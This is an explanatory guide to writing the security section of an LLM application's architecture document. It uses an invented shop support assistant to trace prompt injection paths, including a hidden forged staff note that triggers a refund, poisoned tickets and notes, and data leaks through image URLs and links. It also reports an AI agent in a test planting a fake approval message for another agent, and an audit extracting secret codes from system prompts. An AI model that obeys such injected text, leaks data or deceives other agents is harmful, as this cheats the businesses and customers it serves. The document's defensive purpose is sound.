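# Documenting prompt injection in an LLM application's architecture: attack paths, residual risk and testing

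## What prompt injection is and why some risk always remains

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model depart from the instructions its developer or user gave it. A large language model is a program that takes text and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers build chatbots, email assistants and coding tools around such models by sending them instructions together with whatever material the task needs. An outsider who wrote some of that material can word it to steer the model. Criminals already try this. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as bait for human readers.

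No known measure completely prevents prompt injection. The security section of an application's architecture document (the description of how its parts fit together) therefore has to cover where injected text can enter, which defenses are in place and how much risk remains.

### The support assistant

In an invented example, a shop's support assistant answers customers in a chat window on the shop's website and reads email sent to the support address. For each message, it retrieves past tickets and order notes. It also has three tools, which are functions in ordinary code that the model can invoke by producing a request in an agreed format. One looks up orders, one sends replies and one issues refunds. Refunds of up to $50 go through automatically, while larger ones need staff approval.

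In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic calls prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both access private data and act on someone's behalf. The support assistant can do both.

When a message comes in, the application's code assembles one input. The developer's instructions come first, with the refund policy and a description of the tools, then the retrieved tickets and order notes, then the message itself. The model receives this input as a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which it processes text. Developers mark the parts of the input. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes the usual layout as a trusted instruction followed by outside data, separated by delimiters that vary by model. Chat models use a richer set of labels, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*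 (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes as carrying different degrees of authority. The developer's system instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model should treat a tool's output as information and never as instructions. But the labels are also tokens in the same sequence, and whether they have the effect the developer intended depends on what the model learned in training.

Suppose a customer buys a $48 lamp from a shop that refunds only damaged or returned goods. The lamp arrives intact. He emails the shop's support address with a harmless question about delivery times. Further down, in text too pale for a person to notice, he adds a fake internal note from the shop's staff saying that somebody has already approved his refund.

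The application's code converts the email to plain text, which makes the pale passage as legible as the rest. The code then fetches the customer's order and old tickets, some of which contain real staff notes, and joins everything into one input. The model generates a continuation of that input, and a refund request for $48 is likely to follow a staff note that approves a refund. The refund code checks that the amount is under $50 and pays it. The model then drafts a polite answer about delivery times. To anyone who later opens the ticket, the question and refund look ordinary.

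Every component did what its programmer built it to do. The customer had no permission to issue refunds, but he was able to use the assistant's permission by writing an email.

Plain lying differs from prompt injection. If the customer had falsely claimed that the lamp arrived broken, he would have committed fraud, but the model would have applied the shop's policy to a false claim, much as a clerk might. A security section should treat the two separately because the remedies differ. A rule that the lamp must be returned before a refund is issued addresses the lie, but it addresses the forged staff note only if ordinary code enforces it. If the rule is only a sentence in the model's instructions, the forged note can override it too.

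A model may take the passage for a staff note, even though its label marks it as part of an incoming email, because style can outweigh the label. Ye and colleagues tested this inside several models. They wrapped identical stretches of web text in different role labels and trained classifiers to tell, from the model's internal activations, which label a token sat under. Since the wording never varied, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then put text in the style of a user's request under the label for tool output. In three of the models, the classifiers still scored it as user text with a probability of 79% to 88%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

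### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The lamp email is a case of indirect injection, in which the attacker places the text in content that the application reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's result. In direct injection, the person using the application, here a customer in the chat window, types the text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a common example of indirect injection. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who never uses the recruiter's system himself hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview.

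Definitions of prompt injection differ. Anthropic defines it as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, so its figures don't cover attacks typed into the shop's chat window. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats the primary user's own input as trustworthy, with the caveat that this can be wrong because somebody may trick a user into pasting in hostile text. That is a sensible starting point for an assistant that works for the person typing. But the support assistant works for the shop, and anyone on the internet can open its chat window. Copying the usual assumption into the shop's document would mean treating one of the two main attack paths as trusted input.

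Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own safety rules, for instance to explain how to make a weapon. Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, complained that people kept using his term for jailbreaking. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. The categories overlap in practice. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more authoritative role, and Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, groups the two in its 2025 list.

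The distinction matters to the shop because issuing refunds is the assistant's job, and a $48 refund violates no model maker's safety rules. A model that refused every dangerous request could still refund the lamp, so a reviewer learns very little about refunds from a vendor's jailbreak scores.

### Why SQL injection has a cure and prompt injection does not

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that web developers have known about for almost thirty years. In December 2025, David C argued that the analogy had become dangerous because it leads experienced people to expect a similar fix.

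SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose the shop's order page lets staff search by surname, and careless code pastes whatever they type into the text of a command. A "surname" with the right punctuation can end the value early, and the database engine then executes the rest as further commands. A parameterised query prevents this. The code sends the command with a blank where the surname belongs, and the engine parses the command and fixes its structure before the surname goes into the blank. The surname then can't alter what the command does, whatever characters it contains, so nobody has to recognise a hostile one.

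Narisetty and colleagues compare the older problems of buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (hostile code inserted into a web page). They find that the remedy each time was a structure that kept data separate from commands, and that attempts to detect malicious input failed. They leave the remedy for prompt injection open. A database engine can separate a command from a value because SQL has a formal grammar. English has nothing comparable, so an instruction in an email looks like any other sentence in it.

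David C explains that a model does not distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Researchers try to detect injected instructions, train models to give the developer's text priority, and mark outside content as data. He regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it, but he recommends some of them because they make attacks harder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) contrasts a model's input with computer memory, where an operating system can mark a region as data and the hardware will then not execute anything stored there. No widely adopted equivalent exists for the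 text a model receives.

David C therefore proposes comparing prompt injection to the confused deputy problem instead. In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with extensive rights that someone with fewer rights induces to act for them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies including the NCSC, gives an example that needs no hidden text. An organisation gives a software agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clear the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow both.

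In ordinary software, a programmer can fix the confused deputy problem by making the deputy check who is asking, and whether that person is allowed what they ask for, before it acts. Programmers have no dependable way to build this check into a model, because a refund request that the model outputs carries no reliable record of whose words caused it. David C calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" in this sense. The designer has to plan around this weakness because it is inherent in the model.

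The support assistant's designer should therefore assume that an attacker can do anything that direct access to its tools would allow: look up orders, send replies and issue refunds. A second consequence is a rule of thumb that David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger who emails the shop can ask for a refund but can't issue one, so under this rule the assistant couldn't issue one either while handling his email. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* quotes the rule's author as conceding that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The shop does not fully follow the rule, because it lets the assistant refund up to $50 on its own, and somebody at the shop ought to know that and have agreed to it.

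### Have better models overtaken the argument?

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection since December 2025. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of indirect injections, built with the security firm Gray Swan, two government institutes and others, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with up to 15. The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but adds that this result depends on protective software around the model and that the success rate without it was 3.7%. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) argues that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that models are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

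A security section that ignored these gains would overstate the shop's risk. But they only make attacks less likely to succeed, whereas parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in the queries that use them. The code that enforces the $50 limit is similarly reliable, because it sends every $51 refund to staff, however the request came about. A model with a 0.2% failure rate would fail about twice in a thousand attempts, if the benchmark applies to the shop's email at all, and an attacker can write emails that aren't in the benchmark. Anthropic itself warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. When it used an attacking tool that had been refining its attacks on the same test scenarios, fewer than 1% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios.

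Anthropic fairly adds that the test favored the attacker, since real attackers seldom know the target so well and repeated attempts raise the odds of detection. These limits only partly protect the shop. An outsider can't see its instructions to the model, but he can send emails for free and learn which wording worked when a refund appears on his bank statement.

A low attack success rate also doesn't show why the model resisted. It may have identified the text as coming from an outsider, in which case new phrasings should fail too, or it may have matched the text to attacks in its training. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mainly on this matching. Most of the models they tested ignored ordinary injections almost every time, but followed injections that imitated their own reasoning in more than half of attempts. Those models are older than Opus 5 and the rates may well have fallen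 since, but a low rate still wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Parameterised queries also leave some risk, since a developer can forget to use one. However, a reviewer can search the code for every query and check each of them, whereas there is no corresponding place to look in a model.

It isn't settled whether the problem is permanent. David C says only that there is "a good chance" it will never have a proper fix. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible, but the proof covers models that represent instructions and data in the same space with no enforced separation. A reader commenting under Schneier's post replied that other architectures seem possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as a research problem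 and adds "if attainable". Narisetty and colleagues point out that the absence of a guarantee doesn't mean that defences inside the model always fail. A security section can safely claim only that, with the kind of model the shop can buy today, some chance of a successful injection remains, and nobody can show that it is zero.

### The remaining terms, and who reads the section

A threat model describes what is worth protecting, who might attack it, and what that attacker can and cannot do. Narisetty and colleagues observe that people who disagree about whether a defence works are often assuming different threat models. In the shop's threat model, the assets to protect would be its refund money and its customers' order data, and the attacker would be someone who can send email and use the chat window but can't change the code.

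A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. An incoming email crosses one when the code adds it to the model's input. The model's refund request crosses another on its way to the payment code.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for existing controls. These include controls in ordinary code, such as the refund limit, and controls that only make a successful injection less likely.

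In a mock test, a script replaces the model. The script might request a $500 refund every time, so the tester can check that the surrounding code holds the request for staff approval. A live test calls the real model, normally with harmless substitutes for the real accounts and tools, and can show how often a hostile email leads the model to request a refund.

Three kinds of reader use the security section to make decisions. Maintainers, meaning anyone who later changes, reviews or releases the code, need to work out whether a change opens a new way in or weakens an existing safeguard, and which tests to run again. Adding a tool is an obvious example of such a change, while pasting one more field from the order notes into the model's input and raising the $50 limit are less obvious ones. Security reviewers have to judge whether the author has found all the routes from an outsider's text to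 a harmful action, and whether the safeguards are on those routes and work as claimed.

The person who accepts the risk, perhaps the shop's head of operations, may never read the code. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies tell organisations to set out in policy who owns the risk of such systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NCSC pressed for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls on autonomous agents. The risk owner has to decide whether unattended refunds of up to $50 still count as low-risk, whether a lower limit would do, or whether staff should approve every refund. To decide, that person needs to know how much money the shop could lose and what customer data could be exposed in a successful injection, and how good the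 evidence is that one is unlikely. If the shop can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C advises that this may not be a good use for a language model.

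## Choosing the contents and form of the security section

Maintainers, reviewers and the person who accepts the risk read the security section to make decisions. An item belongs in the section if leaving it out would make one of those decisions worse. Seven items meet this criterion for the support assistant.

| Item | What the shop writes | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and assumptions | Which inputs, stored data and tools the section covers, what it leaves out, and what it takes for granted about attackers and staff | A reviewer decides whether a missing attack is an oversight |
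| Data-flow diagram | Where text comes from, where it goes, and where it crosses a trust boundary | A maintainer decides whether a change opens a new way in |
| Injection paths | Each route from an outsider's text to a harmful action, such as the lamp email's route to a refund | A reviewer decides whether the author has missed a route |
| Controls | What each safeguard does, which paths it covers, and whether it is already running | A maintainer decides whether it is safe to alter a piece of code |
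| Residual risks | What can still go wrong, what it would cost, and who accepted it | The head of operations decides whether unattended refunds continue |
| Tests | What somebody ran, on which version, with what result, and what the tests left out | Whoever releases a new version decides which tests to repeat |
| Owner and review date | A name and a date | Any reader decides whom to ask and how far to trust the page |

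The assumptions are worth writing out even when they look obvious. Suppose the shop's document relies on the assumption that only staff write order notes. A year later, a developer adds a box for delivery instructions at checkout and saves the text as an order note. Customers can now reach the model by a third route, besides chat and email. A maintainer who has read the assumption has a chance of noticing that it no longer holds.

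The scope should also list what the section leaves out. False claims about broken lamps belong in the shop's fraud policy, and staff password security belongs in its general security documentation. One sentence on each saves the reviewer from looking for them here.

### Methods to borrow

In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) starts from the four questions he devised for threat modelling: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good enough job?

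AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* lists the documents to produce for each question. For the first, these are data-flow diagrams, assumptions, design decisions and an account of what the business cares about. For the second, AWS has its own developers write each threat as a sentence in a fixed form. In the lamp example, the sentence would read roughly: "A customer who can email the support address can forge a staff note in his message, which leads the assistant to issue a refund he isn't owed, at the expense of the shop's refund money." The third question produces a numbered list of mitigations, ideally with at least one to prevent each threat and one to detect it. The fourth produces test cases and a review of how the exercise went.

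This covers most of the shop's table, but it has no item for residual risk. AWS considers the threat model complete once it contains diagrams, threats and mitigations. The omission does little harm with SQL injection, which has a reliable fix, but with prompt injection it leaves a mitigation beside every threat, and a hurried reader will assume the problems are solved. The omission also makes the fourth question hard to answer, since nobody can say whether the job was good enough without knowing how much loss the shop will tolerate.

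Data-flow diagrams show components as boxes, data as arrows and trust boundaries as lines across the arrows. Shostack thinks they need no new notation for language models. He also recalls that after a class had discussed why trust boundaries matter, a student called a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good" even though it had none.

Standard diagram notation works, but each arrow needs a label saying who can write the text that travels along it. In a standard diagram of the support assistant, arrows for the developer's instructions, the old tickets and the new email lead to the model, and another arrow leads from the model to the refund code. The diagram doesn't show that text on any of the incoming arrows can cause a refund. The tickets also look safe because they come from the shop's own database, although customers wrote much of what is in them.

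STRIDE is a checklist of threats that security teams have used for more than 25 years. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). Teams commonly check each component of their system for all six.

Applied to each component separately, STRIDE can miss the lamp email, because each component worked as intended. Schneider makes the same objection in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, using EchoLeak, an attack in which an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. He argues that the problem appears only when one applies STRIDE to the whole attack path. Analyzed that way, the lamp email is both spoofing, because the customer poses as staff, and elevation of privilege, because he obtains a refund that only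 the shop can grant.

STRIDE is still useful for everything around the model. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* adapts it to cover conventional threats such as eavesdropping alongside attacks on the model, because an attacker can combine them. Shostack's supplement, PHANTOM-B, lists eight threats specific to language models, starting with prompt injection. He intends it as a memory aid and warns that a real threat may not fit neatly under any one heading. The same is true of STRIDE, and arguing about whether the lamp email is spoofing or tampering doesn't make the system more secure.

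Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security company NCC Group, is blunter. He says designers should treat the model as a potential threat actor and therefore deny it access to anything they would not give an attacker. They should also treat every internal interface the model can call as open to the public. He considers safeguards that rely on a model, such as a second model monitoring the first, useful additions but not adequate as the main defense.

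A reviewer can apply this to the shop in a few minutes by asking whether the shop would put its order lookup on the open internet. If the lookup returns any order to anyone who supplies an order number, the answer is no, and the code should return only orders belonging to the customer in the conversation.

Brauchler's approach is less useful to the head of operations. It treats a model that follows one injection in ten the same as one that follows one in a thousand. That is sensible for setting permissions, but the difference matters to someone estimating losses. The approach also doesn't allow for deliberate exceptions such as the shop's unattended refunds, which the document has to record as a risk that somebody accepted.

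### Where the section fits

Many teams already have a format for architecture documentation. The free template arc42 divides it into twelve parts, including context and scope, building blocks, runtime behavior, concepts that affect the whole system, decisions, quality requirements, and risks. Security usually goes in the part on concepts that affect the whole system.

Following arc42 strictly would scatter the shop's seven items, with the scope near the front, the diagram among the building blocks, and the residual risks near the end. A reviewer tracing the lamp email would have to keep moving between these parts. It is better to keep the section whole under the system-wide concepts and add one line to the risks part for each risk the shop has accepted, with a link back to the section.

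A decision record is a short, dated note that describes a single choice, its circumstances and its consequences. When a team changes its mind, it normally writes a new record to replace the old one and leaves the old text unchanged. This format works well for explaining why the shop allows unattended refunds up to $50 and why it rejected having staff approve every refund. It works much less well for the security section as a whole, because a maintainer would have to read every record in order and work out which ones still apply to find the current safeguards.

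Code repositories often contain a security file, usually named SECURITY.md, that tells outsiders how to report a vulnerability. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, requires reports to include a reproducible demonstration and show harm that crosses one of its documented trust boundaries. Its maintainers typically close reports that show only a prompt injection.

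This is reasonable triage for OpenClaw, because its maintainers already know that a model can be misled, and another demonstration doesn't give them anything to fix. But the shop shouldn't copy the rule. The lamp email doesn't bypass any check in code, because the assistant has permission to issue the refund. Under OpenClaw's rule, the shop might therefore close a report of the attack it most needs to hear about. Its security file should invite reports of any injection that reaches a tool and link to the security section for everything else.

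### Three published examples

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* is among the more thorough examples from a working project. Its structure follows ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. It has a scope table, a diagram with five trust boundaries, a table of six data flows with the protection on each, and a matrix that rates threats by likelihood and impact. It also partly addresses Schneider's objection by linking threats into chains, such as a poisoned web page that leads the agent to send data to an attacker.

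OpenClaw lists its injection entries under *Execution (AML.TA0005)* and states a residual risk for each. It wraps outside content in markers, which the entry on indirect injection describes as "soft guidance an adaptive attacker can erode". A maintainer who reads this will know not to rely on the markers to stop an attack.

An earlier version from February, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), rated the residual risk of direct injection as "Critical" because the software detected attacks without blocking them. The current entry instead describes the risk as dependent on the model. In it, OpenClaw puts the success rate of ordinary attacks on its recommended models in the low single digits, but warns that adaptive attackers still succeed more than 80% of the time against the best defenses. This is more useful than a one-word rating because readers can see which models and attackers the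 risk depends on.

However, the attack success rates that OpenClaw cites need care. The rates, 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from a public contest that scored attacks on concealment as well as execution, whereas the shop loses $48 whether or not the assistant mentions the refund. The contest also didn't test OpenClaw with its own tools and wrapper, and neither the main page nor the injection entries cite a test that did.

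Other parts of the document have also become inconsistent. The risk matrix has the same thirteen threats with the same ratings in both versions, although the entries for those threats changed. Neither matrix includes the threat of an attacker using injection to alter what the agent passes to a tool, which is close to the shop's refund problem and which OpenClaw rates as having high residual risk. In the February version, the data-flow table listed output filtering as an existing protection, while a later entry recommended adding an output filter. Both versions are labelled "1.0-draft", and the newer one no longer has a date. Such inconsistencies are not unusual in a long document that states the same facts in several places, and the shop's section would develop them too if it did that.

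The threat model for LlmGuard, a software library that filters a model's inputs and outputs, looks more reassuring but contains less evidence. It describes four layers of defense that block 90%, then 95%, then 99% of attacks, and finally reach "99.9% coverage". It cites no test for any of these figures and doesn't identify the attacks they cover. The figures may be design targets, but a maintainer could easily read them as measurements.

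LlmGuard lists new attacks, subtle manipulation, attacks that need specialist knowledge, and attackers who adapt as residual risks. These apply to every filter, so they don't help anyone decide whether to use this one. It also proposes accepting the risk of novel jailbreaks if they succeed less than 0.1% of the time, but nobody can measure the success rate of attacks that nobody has seen yet.

*Threat Model*, the document for a package that scans model inputs, tool calls and outputs, is a better guide for the shop's wording. It has a separate heading for areas that the package covers only partially, where code exists but users need "workflow-specific evidence" or further controls before they treat it as robust protection. Disguised injections are on that list, even though the package has several checks for them. The shop could likewise record having a detector separately from having tested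 it on the shop's own email.

### Tables, prose and the number of files

Tables work well for attack paths, controls and tests because every entry has the same fields and the reader usually wants one row. They also make gaps easy to see, such as an empty cell under "last tested".

Tables are a poor format for explaining the reasons behind a risk rating. OpenClaw's table cell for the residual risk of direct injection has to cover the effect of the model, two kinds of attacker and a warning about older models in one sentence. Most writers would just write "Medium", which a reader can neither check nor dispute. The shop should describe each residual risk in a short paragraph and use a table only as an index to those paragraphs.

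AWS recommends keeping the threat model with the application's other documentation and giving ownership of it to the people closest to building and running the application. If the file sits in the same repository as the code, a developer can change the refund tool and the security section together, and a colleague can review both at once. According to GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, the company publishes its method but stores finished threat models in a separate internal repository. That makes sense for a company with many products and a central security team, but for a shop with a single assistant, a second repository is mostly another place that people can forget to update.

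One file is enough for the seven items. Test logs grow with each run and decision records stay fixed, so both are better as separate files that the section links to. Each fact should appear in only one place. OpenClaw does this well for the scope of vulnerability reports. Its threat model refers readers to the security file as the current authority instead of reproducing the full list.

### What ETSI and the EU AI Act ask for

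The European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

The standard requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and to repeat the analysis when they add or change a setting. It recommends that the documentation cover the system's intended scope and limitations, its guardrails, its potential failure modes and a suggested review frequency. Developers should share test findings with operators. They must also tell operators about any threat that developers can't resolve, and operators must then tell users. Prompt injection is such a threat, and both duties would fall on the shop because it builds and runs its own assistant. Its users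 include the customers who use the chat window.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its documentation duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Kovrr's *EU AI Act Compliance Roadmap* summarises these duties. The technical documentation must describe the system's purpose, version, architecture and data flows, and include test records with cybersecurity metrics. As part of a continuous risk-management process, the company must record known and foreseeable risks, the measures against them and the residual risk it accepted. It must update the file after every substantial change and keep it for ten years.

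The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for standalone uses such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The *Digital Omnibus* also lets smaller companies supply the documentation on a simplified form, which the European Commission has to draw up.

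An assistant that answers customers and issues small refunds probably falls outside these categories. That could change if the shop later let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, because that resembles a credit decision. The scope part of the security section is a good place to note this possibility.

### Public or restricted

There are good reasons to keep the section private. A thief who reads about the $50 limit knows to buy a $48 lamp, and if he also reads how the detector works, he knows what to avoid. Brauchler adds that if an application uses a model anyone can download, an attacker who knows the application's instructions and settings can build a copy and practise on it. The shop would then see only the finished attack, not the failed attempts that might have given him away.

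But secrecy is a weak defense. A patient attacker can find the refund limit by making a few purchases. Brauchler also describes how an attacker can recover hidden instructions from an application that can give only two answers, by making each answer depend on a letter of the hidden text.

Secrecy hinders honest people much more than it hinders attackers. A new maintainer who hasn't seen the residual risks may believe that the detector stops injections and therefore raise the refund limit to $200. The shop's penetration testers will spend paid hours rediscovering how the system works, which is why Brauchler wants them to have the architecture documents and the model's instructions from the start. Customers can't watch for a problem if nobody has told them about it.

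The two sides mostly worry about different material. Attackers gain from operational details, such as the exact instructions, the detector's settings and unfixed weaknesses. Maintainers and customers need the conclusions: what the assistant can do, which safeguards can fail and what happens when they do. So the shop should write two versions of the section. Everyone who changes, reviews or tests the assistant should be able to read the full version, since a copy that only the security team can open won't help the developer who is about to raise the limit.

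The public version can be half a page. It should state for customers that the assistant reads email and can issue refunds, that hidden text in a message may mislead it despite the safeguards, and how to report anything odd. It can leave out the refund limit and the detector, but it can't claim that the assistant is "protected against prompt injection", because the full version contradicts that. OpenClaw publishes nearly everything, including the names of the source files that contain its defenses, but this reveals little extra because its code is already public.

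The shop should still assume that the full version will leak one day. If a safeguard would fail once an attacker had read about it, the document should record that as a weakness.

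## Tracing direct and indirect injection paths

Much of the security section depends on the list of injection paths, the routes from an outsider's text to a harmful action, because the shop can't put a safeguard on a route that nobody has found. The author can find them in five steps:

1. List every text that reaches the model. It is safer to save a few complete inputs from the running application and account for each passage than to work from memory.
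2. Name everyone who can write or alter each text, including people whose words somebody else pastes into it.
3. Follow the text into the prompt: which code fetches it, what that code converts or removes, and which label the text arrives under.
4. List what the model can read, call or display while the text is in its input.
5. Name the worst result, assuming the model does exactly what the writer of the text wants.

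In the lamp example, the third step reveals the pale passage because it requires the author to follow the email through its conversion to plain text. The fourth step has to cover the whole conversation, since an email read at the start is still in the model's input when the model requests a refund several steps later. The fifth step leaves out how likely the model is to obey, because that needs testing and an author who estimates it here will be tempted to drop paths that only seem unlikely.

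### Sources and exits that are easy to miss

Attachments are easier to overlook as an injection path than chat messages or emails. If a customer sends a photo of a broken lamp and the model accepts images, it can also read any writing in the photo. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists images among the things that can contain hostile instructions. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's analysis for the security company Forcepoint, adds email footers, support tickets and PDFs with hidden text.

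For each tool, the code sends the model a description that explains when to use it, and later sends whatever the tool returns. The shop wrote the descriptions for its three tools. If it added a delivery company's tracking tool, the company would write that description, and it would be in the model's input even when nobody asked about a parcel. The tracking results might also contain free text that a recipient had typed.

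Text that a model wrote can also carry injected instructions. Suppose the assistant quotes a customer's email in its reply, and the code files the reply under the ticket. When the ticket comes back a month later, the customer's words are inside a message from the shop. Willison (2026) describes a similar problem that Håkon Måløy found in Microsoft Word. Hidden instructions in a source document could lead Copilot to copy them into the document it was drafting, and they could then spread from that document to others.

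The same applies to messages from other agents. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent was trying to get malicious code into a public project. According to Willison, it left a fake message for the next AI agent, saying that the change had been approved and was waiting to go in. This was much the same trick as the forged staff note, but a model wrote the message.

Authors also overlook ways for data to leave, because these can look like formatting. When a chat window displays an image, the browser fetches it from an address in the model's answer. That address can include a customer's details, and whoever runs the server can read them in its logs. A link can leak the same details when somebody clicks it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a phishing email make the assistant search the victim's inbox and put what it found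 into a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a data leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links.

An LLM can leak data through the links it chooses to follow. Anthropic had restricted Claude's tool for opening web pages so that an attacker couldn't make it visit an address containing stolen data, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison recounts how Ayush Paul built a site where Claude's choice of links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed that route. An author who lists only "send email" as a way for data to leave the system would miss routes like this.

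### The path table for the support assistant

The table below describes the assistant before the shop adds further safeguards. The order lookup accepts any order number, the reply tool accepts any address, and the chat window displays links and images. The table includes the $50 limit because it is part of the refund tool.

| Source | Who can write it | Entry point | Powers within reach | Worst outcome |
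|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message (direct) | Anyone who opens the shop's website | The code adds it as the user's message | Look up any order, send replies, refund up to $50 unattended, display links and images | The attacker gets refunds he isn't owed and reads other customers' orders |
| Incoming email (indirect) | Anyone who has the support address | The code converts it to plain text and adds it as the message to answer | Look up any order, send replies, refund up to $50 unattended | The lamp refund, or a reply that sends the attacker another customer's address and purchases |
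| Retrieved past ticket (indirect) | Customers, staff, and the assistant through its earlier replies | The code fetches it by customer or order number and adds it before the new message | Everything available in the chat or email that triggered the retrieval | The text takes effect in someone else's conversation, sends that person's data to the attacker or gives them a false payment link |
| Order note returned by a tool (indirect) | Staff, and customers if any form saves their text as a note | The order lookup returns it while the model is already at work | Everything available in the chat or email that triggered the lookup | The model takes the note for staff approval and pays a refund nobody approved |

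The powers are nearly the same in every row because the code gives the model the same three tools regardless of what it is reading. If the shop later makes the refund tool unavailable when the assistant handles email, only the rows that email can trigger should change, and a reviewer can check that they did.

The ticket row depends on how the code matches tickets to customers, which the document should state because a diagram would probably omit it. If the code fetches only tickets from a customer whose identity it has checked, planted text comes back only in the attacker's own conversations. If it files email under any order number in the subject line, a stranger who knows the number can put text into another customer's history.

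"Staff" in the last row can also include text that staff entered but did not compose. For example, an employee who takes a phone call may type the caller's explanation into the order notes word for word.

The worst outcomes in the table can also involve more than one refund, because the $50 limit applies to each payment and nothing described so far limits how many payments a customer can obtain.

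### Direct injection: taking more than one's own, or only reading the prompt

A customer using a shop's chat assistant may get it to do something the shop wouldn't let him do himself, such as open a stranger's order, or he may only get it to recite the developer's instructions. People call both direct injection, but the first exceeds the customer's permissions, while the second may do no harm.

To tell them apart, the author can compare the result with what the same customer could do after logging in to the shop's website. The assistant's own login can't show the difference, because it works for every order. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized, and tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. In the chat window, that is one customer.

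A user can exceed their rights even when there is no tool to misuse. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes a car dealership's chatbot that in 2023 agreed to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and called the offer legally binding. The vendor withdrew the bot. The shop's assistant could similarly promise a refund it has no power to pay, and staff would have to deal with a customer who has that promise in writing.

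Their own study, an audit from November 2026, concerns people who read the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues took 363 models from the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, and fixed the list on 6 October. They gave every model the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to talk each model into revealing the code. Software between the agent and the models hid the code from the agent and reported only whether it had succeeded, which meant that the exact code had appeared in a reply.

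The agent got the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. It failed with 50, and the researchers discarded 17 that they couldn't test with text. It also succeeded with four models released after the list closed. Most successful conversations took a single message. Of the 300 successes, 170 involved a language other than English, usually French. This doesn't show that French works better, because the agent tried French first and stopped testing each model once it had succeeded.

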